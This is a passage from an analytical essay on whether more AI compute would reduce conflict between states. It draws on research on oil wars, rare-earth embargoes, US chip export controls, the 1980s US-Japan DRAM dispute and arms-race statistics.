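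In a glut, rents would fall for the newest chips as well as the old ones, data centres would sit idle, buyers would cancel orders, and waits for memory and transformers would shorten. Some possible signs appeared in November 2026. SpaceX cut the rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, which cites the research firm SemiAnalysis. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips, and SpaceX was offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, about 23 per cent below the current price. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, treated this as an early warning of a glut.

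But the lower Blackwell rent only brought small customers roughly into line with what SpaceX already charged large ones, such as Anthropic and Google. The H200's current price works out at about $6.50 an hour, well above the $4.56 reported in September. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer, rising for some tightly connected clusters, and rising on average, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the compute getting more expensive is the kind companies use to train the most advanced models, which a state trying to get ahead would also want most.

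A glut of chips would probably not last as long as the glut of fibre did. Fibre stays useful for decades, but AI chips are out of date within a few years, so the surplus would shrink quickly once companies stopped adding to it.

The cause of a glut would matter as much as its size. If companies built too much, spending on compute might fall while the quantity in use kept rising. That would suggest inelastic demand and be the best evidence so far for Altman's claim. If customers instead found AI less useful than they had expected, compute would become less worth fighting over for a reason unrelated to supply.

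A glut also might not reach every country. Parekh expects that new American limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres will free some capacity for American companies, at least for a while. The price of renting compute could then fall in the United States while Chinese companies ran short of it.

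## Do states fight over scarce energy?

People predicted wars over oil and water long before Altman predicted them over AI. In *Environment, Scarcity, and Violence* (1999), the Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon argued that shortages of farmland, forests and fresh water cause violence in poor countries. He expected most of this violence to occur within states, as people migrated, groups competed for what was left and governments lost control. He thought states were more likely to fight each other over oil and minerals, because a government can turn those into military power much faster than it can cropland. In *Resource Wars* (2001), the American security scholar Michael Klare went further and expected growing demand for limited supplies of oil, water and minerals to become a leading cause of war between states.

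If Klare was right, countries that need oil should attack countries that have it, more often when it is expensive, and a large new supply should make war less likely. Oil is also a favourable case for the theory. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, scarcity leads to war when demand is inelastic, as it is for oil.

### Oil near borders

If states fight to capture oil, the fields closest to a border should tempt them most. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2013), in *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars*, tested this on 606 pairs of countries that share a border or lie within 400 miles of each other by sea. For each year after the Second World War, they measured how far each country's nearest oil or gas field was from the other country. They then checked whether the two countries had used force against each other, including blockades, seizures and clashes as well as wars.

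| Where the oil is | Chance of hostilities in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither country has any | 3.1% |
| One country has it, right at the border | 11.6% |
| One has it at the border, the other far away | 8.6% |
| Both have it, at the same middling distance | 4.1% |

The risk falls quickly as the oil gets farther from the border. Their estimates imply a risk of about 6 per cent when one country has oil 100 kilometres from the border, and no extra risk by about 300 kilometres. Full-scale war, with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, was much rarer. Its average risk was 0.4 per cent a year, rising to 2.6 per cent when only one country had oil and that oil lay at the border.

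The effect of oil's distance from the border helps to rule out the explanation that oil-rich countries fight more because they can afford more weapons. Oil can pay for weapons wherever it is, but an invader can reach it more easily near the border. The pattern also held when Israel was excluded, and for oil discovered after the border was set. But there were too few discoveries and border changes to show reliably what happens between the same two neighbours after oil is found. When Caselli and colleagues tried to estimate this, most of their results lost statistical significance.

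Kikuta (2026), in *Claimability in International Relations*, had more to work with, using records of over 600,000 exploratory wells. Among places where companies have drilled equally often, striking a giant field is largely a matter of luck, so the discoveries resemble an experiment. On average, they had no significant effect on military conflict between states. But when the field was in an area that more than one state could claim under international norms, such as overlapping waters, the chance of conflict rose by 11.69 percentage points. The effect lasted for decades. (Conflict here includes threats and shows of force.)

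These discoveries in disputed areas didn't increase fuel production or government revenue, but the states involved built up their armed forces. Kikuta suggests that oil can become a symbol of national wealth, which makes the territory harder to share. If so, a discovery can worsen a dispute even when it doesn't increase revenue.

### Exporters as attackers

Colgan's *Petro-Aggression* found that countries with a lot of oil are more often the attackers, whereas we would expect them to be targets if scarcity caused wars. He defined a petrostate as one whose net oil exports make up at least a tenth of its economy. From 1945 to 2001, petrostates averaged 0.69 militarised disputes a year, compared with 0.44 for other states. They started disputes at almost twice the rate of other states, but were targets only 30 per cent more often.

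Colgan argues that oil income goes straight to the government, which can use it to buy political support. A leader who loses a war normally risks losing office, but one with oil money may survive. Saddam Hussein took Iraq into two costly wars, gained nothing significant from either and stayed in power. Colgan thinks oil income is most dangerous after a revolution, which tends to produce ambitious leaders and remove the people who might restrain them. Libya under Muammar Qaddafi spent up to a quarter of its revenue on its military in some years, according to the Wilson Center's *Petro-Aggression*. Saudi Arabia, which had oil but no revolution, started far fewer conflicts.

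The effect of being a revolutionary petrostate may depend on a single war, the Iran-Iraq War. In *Oil and War*, an exchange between Colgan and his critics, the critics add a variable for the 18 observations that cover Iran and Iraq from 1980 to 1988, and the effect is no longer statistically significant.

De Soysa, Gartzke and Lie (2011) also found that petrostates start more low-level disputes, but found no evidence that others attack them more often. They argue that powerful importers protect their oil suppliers, which leaves those suppliers freer to start disputes. Caselli and colleagues, by contrast, found that among the neighbouring countries in their data, the state with oil was less likely to be the attacker, especially when its oil was near the border.

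Studies of oil prices contradict each other even more directly. Hendrix's *Oil Prices and Interstate Conflict Behavior* examined 153 countries from 1947 to 2001 and found that oil exporters got into more disputes when prices were high. An increase of $18.60 a barrel from the average of $33.81 went with 13 per cent more disputes, according to The American Interest's *Do High Oil Prices Mean More International Conflict* (2018). Hendrix found no such increase among countries that don't export oil. *Oil Prices and International Conflict* (Blankenship, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for exporters. When the price rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, the number of disputes a typical petrostate started each year fell by about half, from 0.025 to 0.012. Petrostates were also more likely to target each other when oil was cheap.

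Neither result strongly supports the scarcity theory. If Hendrix is right, expensive oil makes sellers, but not buyers, more aggressive. If Blankenship and colleagues are right, abundance makes sellers more aggressive.

High oil prices seem to increase violence inside oil-producing countries. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) combined 46 natural experiments on commodity prices and civil conflict. Price changes had no effect on average across all commodities. Higher prices for farm goods reduced conflict, probably because they create work that competes with joining a militia. Higher oil prices increased it, because oil offers few jobs and a lot to steal. The oil effect was small, estimated in the paper's 2020 draft at 0.01 standard deviations of conflict for each standard deviation of price. Data centres are also expensive and employ few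 people, but they are much less useful to rebels than oil pipelines.

### Why seizing oil rarely pays

The political scientist Emily Meierding thinks the statistics can mislead because states may fight in places that have oil without fighting for the oil. She examined what leaders wanted in 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 over territory that had oil or gas, or was thought to. *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars* (Meierding 2020) summarises the results, which come from her book *The Oil Wars Myth*.

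| Meierding's category | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Classic oil war | A state starts a major war to get oil | None |
| Oil gambit | A state that fears for its survival seizes oil as a last resort | Iraq in Kuwait, 1990 |
| Oil campaign | A state already at war attacks to get oil | Britain in Mosul, Germany in the Caucasus, Japan in the Dutch East Indies |
| Oil spat | A brief, mild clash over oil | About 20, including Greece and Turkey |
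| Red herring | States fight over something else in a place with oil | Most of the rest |

Meierding argues that conquest is a poor way to get oil. The invasion may wreck the wells and pipelines, and the local population may resist the occupation for years. Other countries may impose sanctions or send troops, as they did after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Even a successful conqueror may struggle to attract the foreign companies that finance and manage production. In her book's conclusion, *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, she adds that states can nearly always buy oil instead. They avoided classic oil wars when a barrel cost less than $10 and when it cost more than $145. She expects no peace dividend from cheaper oil, because states weren't fighting over it when it was expensive.

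States may rarely fight over other scarce resources either. Meierding cites research by Aaron Wolf that found no wars over water between 1918 and 1994, and only seven skirmishes. European empires did fight for gold, spices and salt in earlier centuries, but she thinks nationalism and norms against conquest had made such wars harder by the time oil became valuable.

One objection to Meierding's count of oil wars is that it depends on where one war ends and another begins. She treats Japan's invasion of the Dutch East Indies as part of its existing war with China. Someone who treats the Pacific War as a new war could say that oil was a main reason for it. Another objection is that oil wars might be rare because powerful states prevent them, as de Soysa and colleagues suggest. In that case, the record shows that deterrence works, but is weaker evidence about whether oil is worth taking. Meierding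 disagrees, arguing that the American military presence in the Gulf helped provoke the invasion of Kuwait.

Meierding's findings conflict less with the border studies than they first seem to. Most of the hostilities that Caselli and colleagues counted fell short of war, and some were presumably what Meierding calls oil spats. They also found a higher rate of war near border oil, which is harder for her to explain, although a correlation can't show what the leaders wanted. Kikuta's result suggests that valuable resources are most dangerous where states already have competing claims.

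Meierding also warns that belief in oil wars could make them happen. Governments that expect others to seize oil may hoard it and restrict trade. A country that can no longer buy the oil it needs may then decide to take it. The same could happen with compute if governments acted on Altman's warning by keeping chips from one another.

### Japan in 1941

By 1941, Japan had been fighting in China for four years, largely on American fuel. It bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States, which produced more than half the world's supply. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in America. Historians disagree about whether he meant to stop all oil sales, but officials wouldn't release the money Japan needed to buy the oil. Britain and the Dutch authorities imposed restrictions too. Japan had enough oil in storage for about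 two years, or less if its navy had to fight.

Under the embargo, Japan's position worsened every month, as it used up oil it couldn't replace and the United States built more warships. Its leaders were in much the same position as the declining state in the earlier two-year example, which attacks because its prospects will be worse next year. Japan might have recovered its oil supply by withdrawing from China, but it would still have depended on a supplier that could make further demands. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor so that the American fleet couldn't interfere while Japanese forces seized South-East Asia and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

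The world had plenty of oil, but Japan lacked access to it. Twice as many wells in Texas would not have helped, because the United States would not have sold Japan the oil. Japan's shortage fits the argument about distribution better than Altman's argument about quantity.

Embargoes don't usually lead to attacks like this. The United States endured the Arab oil embargo of 1973 without seizing any wells, partly because it produced much of its own oil and could buy more elsewhere. Japan produced hardly any oil, couldn't buy enough elsewhere and was already at war. Weakly defended oilfields were also within its reach. Meierding is probably right that Japan wouldn't have fought for oil without the war in China, but it might not have attacked the United States in December 1941 without the embargo.

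### Kuwait in 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when oil was plentiful and Iraq wanted higher prices. Iraq owed an estimated $80 billion after its war with Iran, and its 1989 oil revenue of $13.3 billion was about half its prewar level. Kuwait was pumping more than its OPEC quota to push the price down, because it believed cheap oil would encourage people to use more and discourage the search for substitutes.

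Iraq asked Kuwait to forgive $8 billion of debt and give it another $10 billion, and Kuwait refused. In July the Kuwaiti oil minister promised to respect the quota, then said days later that from October Kuwait would again pump as much as it liked. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained to the Arab League about this overproduction and accused Kuwait of stealing $2.4 billion of oil from a field on their border. He said such behaviour amounted to military aggression.

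*The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (Chardell, 2023) draws on Iraqi archives and argues that money alone doesn't explain the invasion. As the Soviet Union weakened, Saddam expected that nobody could restrain the United States for about five years. He believed that America and Israel would use that time to destroy his government, and that Israel was about to bomb Iraq as it had in 1981. Kuwait's overproduction of oil convinced him that its rulers were part of the plot. Until late July, the more likely plan was to seize two islands and a strip of land. Saddam chose to take the whole country because he thought it would give him more leverage to deter the United States and Israel.

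Meierding reaches a similar conclusion from the Iraqi records. Colgan adds that Iraq's own oil mattered as well as Kuwait's, because it had helped Saddam remove anyone who could have stopped him. These explanations are compatible. Low oil prices put Iraq under pressure, Saddam's fear led him to see this as an attack, and he could invade Kuwait without much risk of losing office.

This case matters to the argument about abundance because one producer's extra supply harmed another. A glut helps buyers but can be disastrous for a government that depends on revenue from sales. A glut of compute might similarly hurt Taiwan and South Korea, which earn a great deal from chips. They are unlikely to respond as Iraq did, because they depend on American protection and their economies don't rely on a single government-controlled export.

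### Did the shale boom bring peace?

Between 2008 and 2019, American oil production rose from about 5 million barrels a day to about 12 million, as companies learned to extract oil from shale. This increased total supply and made the United States much less dependent on imports. If scarcity draws countries into wars, American involvement in the Middle East should have declined.

There is some reason to think that states fight over scarce energy. CleanTechnica's *Military Interventions Dominated By Need For Oil* (2015) reports that oil importers intervene in other countries' civil wars, while countries with enough oil of their own rarely do. One of its comparisons is wrong, however. It contrasts Britain's intervention in Nigeria in the late 1960s, when Britain imported most of its oil, with its supposed absence from the civil war in Sierra Leone, which had little or no oil. British troops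 did intervene in Sierra Leone in 2000, when Britain was a net exporter of oil.

The American record is mixed too. In September 2019, an attack that Washington blamed on Iran briefly halved Saudi oil production, and the United States did not strike back. A president more worried about imports might have. But in January 2020, the year the United States became a net exporter of petroleum, it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

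Shale more clearly made it easier for the United States to put economic pressure on other oil exporters. A 2011 US law allowed sanctions on buyers of Iranian oil only if the president found that the world had enough oil from other sources. Rising American production helped to meet that condition, and Iran's exports fell by about half. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. In *Windfall* (2017), Meghan O'Sullivan argued that the shale boom strengthened American foreign policy without freeing the country from the Middle East. Oil has a world price, so a crisis in the Gulf still raises what Americans pay.

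In that case, abundance may have increased coercion and temporarily reduced the risk of war, because sanctions gave the United States an alternative to bombing.

### The Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, starting a regional war. An oil shortage can't explain the decision, since Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost only about $72.50 a barrel beforehand. The United States was also the world's largest oil producer. Its plentiful energy didn't keep it out of the war and may have made the economic risk look more acceptable, although we don't know how much this mattered to American leaders.

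Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which most Gulf oil and gas reaches the sea. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calls the result the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Energy infrastructure news* (2026), a log of attacks and closures. Strikes also disabled about 17 per cent of Qatar's liquefied natural gas (LNG) capacity for three to five years. A ceasefire in April and an agreement in June brought prices back to pre-war levels, but the truce collapsed in July. The United States then blockaded Iranian ports, while Iran required ships to get permits and pay tolls. By mid-July the Atlantic Council's *Dire straits* (2026) was urging officials to plan for an extended energy crisis.

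Alternative routes helped less than their capacity suggested. Saudi Arabia can send up to 7 million barrels a day to the Red Sea by pipeline, avoiding Hormuz. The Jerusalem Post's *How the Iran war could affect oil prices* reported that attacks shut the pipeline in September and that loading stopped at the Red Sea port of Yanbu. By the end of the month, the pipeline was carrying about half its capacity.

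Abundant American energy softened the effects but did not remove them. The United States supplied 172 million barrels of a record 400-million-barrel release from emergency stocks, and its LNG exports reached new highs. By October, the European gas price had still more than doubled from its pre-war level, and Brent crude was up by more than a third. The American government was also considering limits on diesel exports, which suggests it was worried about supplies at home. In November, Brent was still about $93 a barrel, and the IEA called the crisis an unprecedented threat to energy security, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Crisis Becomes the Biggest Threat to Energy Security, IEA Says* (2026).

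The war also threatened the supply of compute. It brought drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf and disrupted a source of helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. Before the war, Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium, mostly as a by-product of natural gas, and supplied roughly 30 per cent of Taiwan's LNG. Building more data centres in America would not protect the supply of helium or LNG.

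### From oil to chips

A captured chip factory is much harder to keep running than a captured oilfield. So if states almost never start wars to take oilfields, they have even less reason to start one just to take a chip factory.

Meierding's other explanation for the lack of oil wars is that states can buy oil, but this explanation is much weaker for chips. Oil comes from dozens of countries, so a state cut off by one supplier can usually find another. China has no alternative supplier for the best AI chips. More compute would make the chip market resemble the oil market only if it came from more independent suppliers, or if the existing suppliers could sell to anyone.

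Location may also matter more for chips than for most oil. Kikuta found that discoveries led to conflict in areas that several states could claim, and the most important chip factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims. This doesn't show that China wants Taiwan for its chips, since its claim is older than the chip industry, but valuable resources have made disputes over such places worse.

Colgan's mechanism probably applies less well to compute. Chip companies employ many skilled people and pay taxes, but they don't give a dictator easy money. Compute could still embolden a government by making its military stronger or its economy less vulnerable to retaliation, as domestic oil may have done for the United States.

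Japan's position in 1941 is the closest parallel to the chip controls, but losing access to new chips would not stop a state's data centres from working, as running out of oil would have stopped Japan's navy from sailing. The state would soon have a much smaller share of the world's compute, but it could still do everything it could do before. Its leaders would have time to look for other suppliers or develop their own supply, as buyers of rare earths have tried to do. They would feel pressure like Japan's only if they believed that falling behind for a few years would leave them at a rival's mercy.

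## Does new supply end economic coercion?

Importers have been looking for rare earths outside China since 2010, yet in 2026 China could still threaten to cut off their supply. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are used in the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Their history is the closest thing we have to a test of whether building more supply ends a state's power to withhold it. Conflict here means economic coercion, which most resource disputes don't go beyond, and abundance mainly means more total supply.

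### Chokepoints as weapons

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that much of the world economy runs through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can shut others out. Many scholars had expected global trade to prevent such coercion by making countries depend on each other, so that none could hurt another without hurting itself. One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments, which the United States and its allies used against Iran. Farrell and Newman call this use of hubs "weaponized interdependence". It works badly in the oil market, which has no single point of control.

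Using a chokepoint also gives other countries a reason to get around it. When Washington barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American supplies in 2018, Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman think the fastest change would come if America's allies stopped trusting it, since they are the most able to build alternatives. So a state that uses its leverage should expect to lose it eventually, but we can't tell from the theory how long that takes or whether the substitutes survive.

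### The 2010 dispute between China and Japan

On 7 September 2010, a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near islands that both countries claim. Japan arrested the captain and extended his detention on 19 September. Two days later, Japanese companies reported that rare earths had stopped leaving Chinese ports. China produced 97 per cent of the world's supply at the time. Japan released the captain within days, but shipments remained irregular until mid-November.

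Beijing denied imposing an embargo, and researchers still disagree about whether there was one. China had already cut its export quotas for the rest of the year by 72 per cent in July, according to *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi 2018). So exporters may have been running out of quota. Several works, including *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?*, question the embargo, and some sceptics say that Japan's import figures are inconsistent with one.

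Wang, Cook and Teixeira, in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, argue that the stoppage was real. Traders hadn't expected the quotas to run out before late October, and even exporters with plenty of quota left stopped shipping. In a Japanese government survey, all 31 responding firms that traded in rare earths reported obstacles. Monthly import figures can't settle the question, because they could miss a stoppage that began late in September, and a rising price can hide a fall in tonnage.

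Vekasi points out that Japanese officials and companies had a motive to exaggerate. Still, the timing is hard to explain without some official involvement, though Beijing never admitted giving an order. The pressure may have helped free the captain, but it did not win China the islands, which Japan nationalised in 2012.

### A price spike, new mines and a collapse

Prices rose everywhere, not just in Japan. Cerium, one of the most common rare earths, went from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to $150.55 in July 2011, according to Human Progress' *China’s Rare Earths Aren’t as Rare as You Think*.

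The Japanese government offered about $513 million in subsidies to cut its reliance on China for rare earths by a third. Of the 160 projects that qualified, 65 aimed to use less of the metals or replace them, 62 to recycle them, and only seven to find new suppliers. Using less was often quicker than opening a mine. Some glassmakers replaced the cerium oxide in their polishing powders with materials such as zirconium, according to Ifri-CIGS (2012), a French and Japanese series of opinion pieces.

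New supply took longer. The Japanese company Sumitomo agreed a joint venture in Kazakhstan in June 2010 and opened a plant there in 2012. Lynas, an Australian company with Japanese backing, started refining in Malaysia at about the same time. In California, Molycorp revived the Mountain Pass mine, which had closed in 2002. By early 2018, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports had fallen from over 90 per cent to around 60 per cent, although some of the metal Japan bought from Vietnam had come from Chinese mines.

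Vekasi tested whether the embargo caused this shift or whether Japan was just reacting to quotas and prices. The United States faced similar quotas and prices but no embargo, and it diversified less. Using a statistical model, she also found that quotas and prices don't fully explain Japan's shift. This supports Farrell and Newman, but the evidence comes from one dispute and two countries. The embargo, the deepest quota cuts and the price spike also all came within about a year, so their effects are hard to separate.

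The shortage didn't last. Demand fell, new mines opened, and Chinese companies evaded their government's quotas. By 2014 cerium cost about $5 a kilogram again. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the quotas that year, and China dropped them. *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly* (Beattie, 2015) gave the free market as much credit as the WTO for defeating China's attempt to corner the trade. Molycorp filed for bankruptcy five months after the article was published.

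### China's controls of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for high-performance magnets. Within two months, carmakers in several countries had stopped some production lines for lack of magnets.

In October, China announced controls on five more rare earths and on products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in South Korea and agreed a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. The licences introduced in April are still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

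On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months, a day before it was due to end, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later, after another summit, it extended a separate suspension until 27 January 2027. That suspension covers controls on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to the United States, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). These short extensions let Beijing keep the threat of controls in place while the two governments negotiate a longer trade deal.

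Japan made the most determined effort to diversify after 2010, but more than 15 years later it too is still exposed. Wong and Jennings, in *China and Japan aren't talking. Will their rare earth trade go quiet?*, describe growing fears of a broad ban on rare earth exports to Japan at a time when relations are poor and China has already restricted some minerals.

### Why plentiful ore did not end the leverage

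China has only about 30 per cent of the world's rare-earth reserves. Its share of mining fell from 97 per cent in 2010 to about 61 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Human Progress. But it still does 92 per cent of the processing, which separates the metals from the ore and from each other. Many of the new mines outside China therefore supplied Chinese refineries. Myanmar is a major source of ore and sends all of it to China. The Mountain Pass mine reopened under new owners after Molycorp's bankruptcy and for years also sent its ore to China for refining.

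China took decades to build this position. It gave exporters tax rebates from 1985, invested state money, and benefited from shallow deposits and weak environmental rules. In 1994, American and Chinese production differed by only 10,000 tons. Less than ten years later, the United States produced almost nothing and China produced more than 80,000 tons.

Low prices then discouraged competitors. Suppose a refinery outside China needs $15 a kilogram to cover its costs. The price is usually $10, but it rises to $100 in a year when China imposes an embargo. If embargoes happen in a fraction p of years, the refinery's average price is 100p + 10(1 − p). It breaks even when p = 5/90, or one year in 18. If a glut cuts the usual price to $5, the refinery needs an embargo about every nine or ten years to break even. In either case, it could go bankrupt while waiting for an embargo.

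In this example, abundance makes independence more expensive. A dominant supplier can protect its position by selling cheaply and rarely using its power, and a cautious buyer has to pay extra to keep a second supplier in business. The US government eventually did so in July 2025, when it guaranteed the owner of Mountain Pass at least $110 a kilogram for its main magnet material for ten years.

More data centres would make compute more plentiful without adding a rival to TSMC or ASML. More mines had roughly the same effect on rare earths.

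### American controls on chips

Since October 2022, the United States has required licences for sales to China of the best AI chips and the tools to make them, and it has stopped Americans from helping China's most advanced fabs. It expanded these controls in 2023 and 2024. They also cover many goods that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment, so Washington can restrict what a Taiwanese factory or a Dutch toolmaker sells. China copied this method in October 2025, when it imposed controls on foreign products containing its rare earths. Farrell and Newman had predicted that states targeted by such tactics might use them against their rivals.

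The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports since January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In April, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. In May, the administration said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and that summer it allowed H20 sales again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the government got 25 per cent, and a new licensing policy followed in January 2026.

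Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, partly to support domestic chipmakers. It could also resist Thompson's proposal to keep China dependent on Taiwanese chips.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips (12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that American export rules use). Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

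According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt if they report every month. Recommendation systems used by shops and social media companies are also exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

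New data centres in South-East Asia gave Chinese companies more compute, which the United States could take away by regulation because the chips depended on American technology. Building in more countries did not weaken American leverage, and may have increased the number of places where the United States could use it. But the regulation also gives five more governments a reason to look for another supplier.

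### Did the controls slow China down or speed it up?

There is good evidence that the controls have limited how many chips China can make. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had planned to make hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, according to an analyst quoted in ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. The controls held it to the low tens of thousands. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

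In November 2026, Tencent delayed its next AI model and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). An analyst at Counterpoint Research blamed the American chip controls. But the remote-access rule was only days old, and chips were scarce outside China too. Parekh puts the American lead in AI at three to six months and suggests it could grow to nine.

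Critics reply that the controls are helping China to become self-sufficient. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reports on research that reached this conclusion. Huawei, which Trump tried to cripple in his first term, is now central to China's AI industry. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who expect demand for cheap AI services to speed up the move to domestic chips. The newspaper has an interest in presenting sanctions as futile, but the article also cites a forecast that the American lead could widen through 2027.

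SMIC's early progress is weaker evidence for the critics than it seems. The company was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, three months before the main controls began, so those controls can't have prompted its progress, although earlier American measures against ZTE and Huawei may have.

Smuggling makes it harder to judge the controls by how well Chinese AI has done. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is not far below what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Chinese companies also rented American chips abroad and trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Because they could get around the loose controls in place before November 2026, their success in that period doesn't show that they could keep up under strict ones.

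The two sides may be describing the same policy at different times. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports experts' view that the curbs reduce China's access to chips now and give it more reason to develop its own. Cheap Chinese rare earths drove foreign producers out of business, whereas American controls help a foreign producer, Huawei, by removing its strongest competitor from its home market. Chinese customers who cannot buy Nvidia's best chips will buy Huawei's worse ones, and Huawei can spend the revenue on improving them. Controls on chipmaking tools, however, limit how many chips Huawei can get made.

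The time China needs to replace foreign suppliers is therefore crucial. Japan took about eight years to reduce China's share of its rare-earth imports to around 60 per cent, even though many countries had ore and Japan could cut its own demand. China has to reproduce machines that only one company makes. But it has a much larger domestic market than Japan had, and its government has been willing to spend heavily for years.

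Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes the American choice as making deals with China or enforcing the controls strictly, and considers a middle path more likely. If the United States takes that path and keeps changing what China may buy, China has a strong reason to replace American chips and can use the ones it does get to compete in the meantime.

### When the glut is the problem

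In the 1980s, plentiful chips caused a dispute between the United States and Japan, which were allies. Japanese companies had built many new factories for DRAM, the standard type of memory chip. Computer sales then slowed, and within about a year the price of a common DRAM chip fell from more than $3 to less than $1. American manufacturers lost a lot of money, and most of them, including Intel, stopped making DRAM. They accused their Japanese competitors of selling below cost, and Japan of keeping foreign chips out of its market.

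Under the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement, signed in September 1986, the United States suspended its cases against Japanese companies for selling below cost, and Japan agreed to prevent such sales in America and other countries. In a secret letter, Japan also acknowledged an American expectation that foreign companies would win a fifth of the Japanese chip market within five years, about twice their existing share. In April 1987, President Reagan decided that Japan was not keeping the agreement and put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers and televisions.

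Japan's government had already pressed its companies to produce fewer chips. Prices rose, and by 1988 American computer makers were struggling to find enough memory. Kumar lists American restrictions on Japanese memory as one cause of past chip shortages.

During the glut, Japan had more chips than it could sell, which gave the United States leverage as a large buyer. Sellers have that leverage when buyers have nowhere else to go, so abundance can move the power to coerce from one country to another without reducing it. The United States could put similar pressure on South Korea or Taiwan if a glut of AI chips threatened American manufacturers.

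During its semiconductor dispute with the United States in the 1980s, Japan depended on American military protection, and nobody threatened to use force. But the dispute helped South Korea, because Samsung profited from the higher memory prices that followed the 1986 trade agreement. None of the three companies that now make high-bandwidth memory for AI chips is Japanese.

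## Do arms build-ups lead to war?

If compute brings military power, rivals may see a country that doubles its data centres as similar to one that doubles its fleet. Historians and political scientists have long studied build-ups of fleets and armies, and they disagree about whether these lead to war. Here, "conflict" mostly means war, and "abundance" means more compute in total.

The Roman writer Vegetius advised rulers who wanted peace to prepare for war, since few enemies will attack a well-armed state. Others think that arming frightens neighbouring states, which arm in turn until a dispute they could have settled becomes a war. In an essay first published in 1958, Huntington (1987) asked when an arms race is a prelude to war and when it is a substitute for one. An arms race requires two states whose military preparations are directly tied to each other, so a larger defence budget in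 one country does not by itself amount to an arms race.

### Counting disputes and wars

Much of the statistical debate began with the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 examined 99 serious disputes between great powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not reproduce Wallace's result for disputes between 1816 and 1970. Most of Wallace's wars came from the two world wars, which he had split into pairs of opponents. If three allies fight two enemies, that method can record six wars, even if one decision started them all. Wallace's measure could also register a race when only one side was arming. In Diehl's recount, 3 of the 13 disputes that followed a race became wars, compared with 9 of the 73 other disputes.

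Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) repeated the test with different measures of arming and different lists of disputes. Whichever measure or list she used, disputes that followed an arms race were more likely to become wars, and leaving out the controversial pairs of countries from the world wars made little difference. She also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending peacefully were between countries that went to war within five years.

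| Count | Disputes after an arms race | Became wars | Other disputes | Became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 82% | 71 | 4% |
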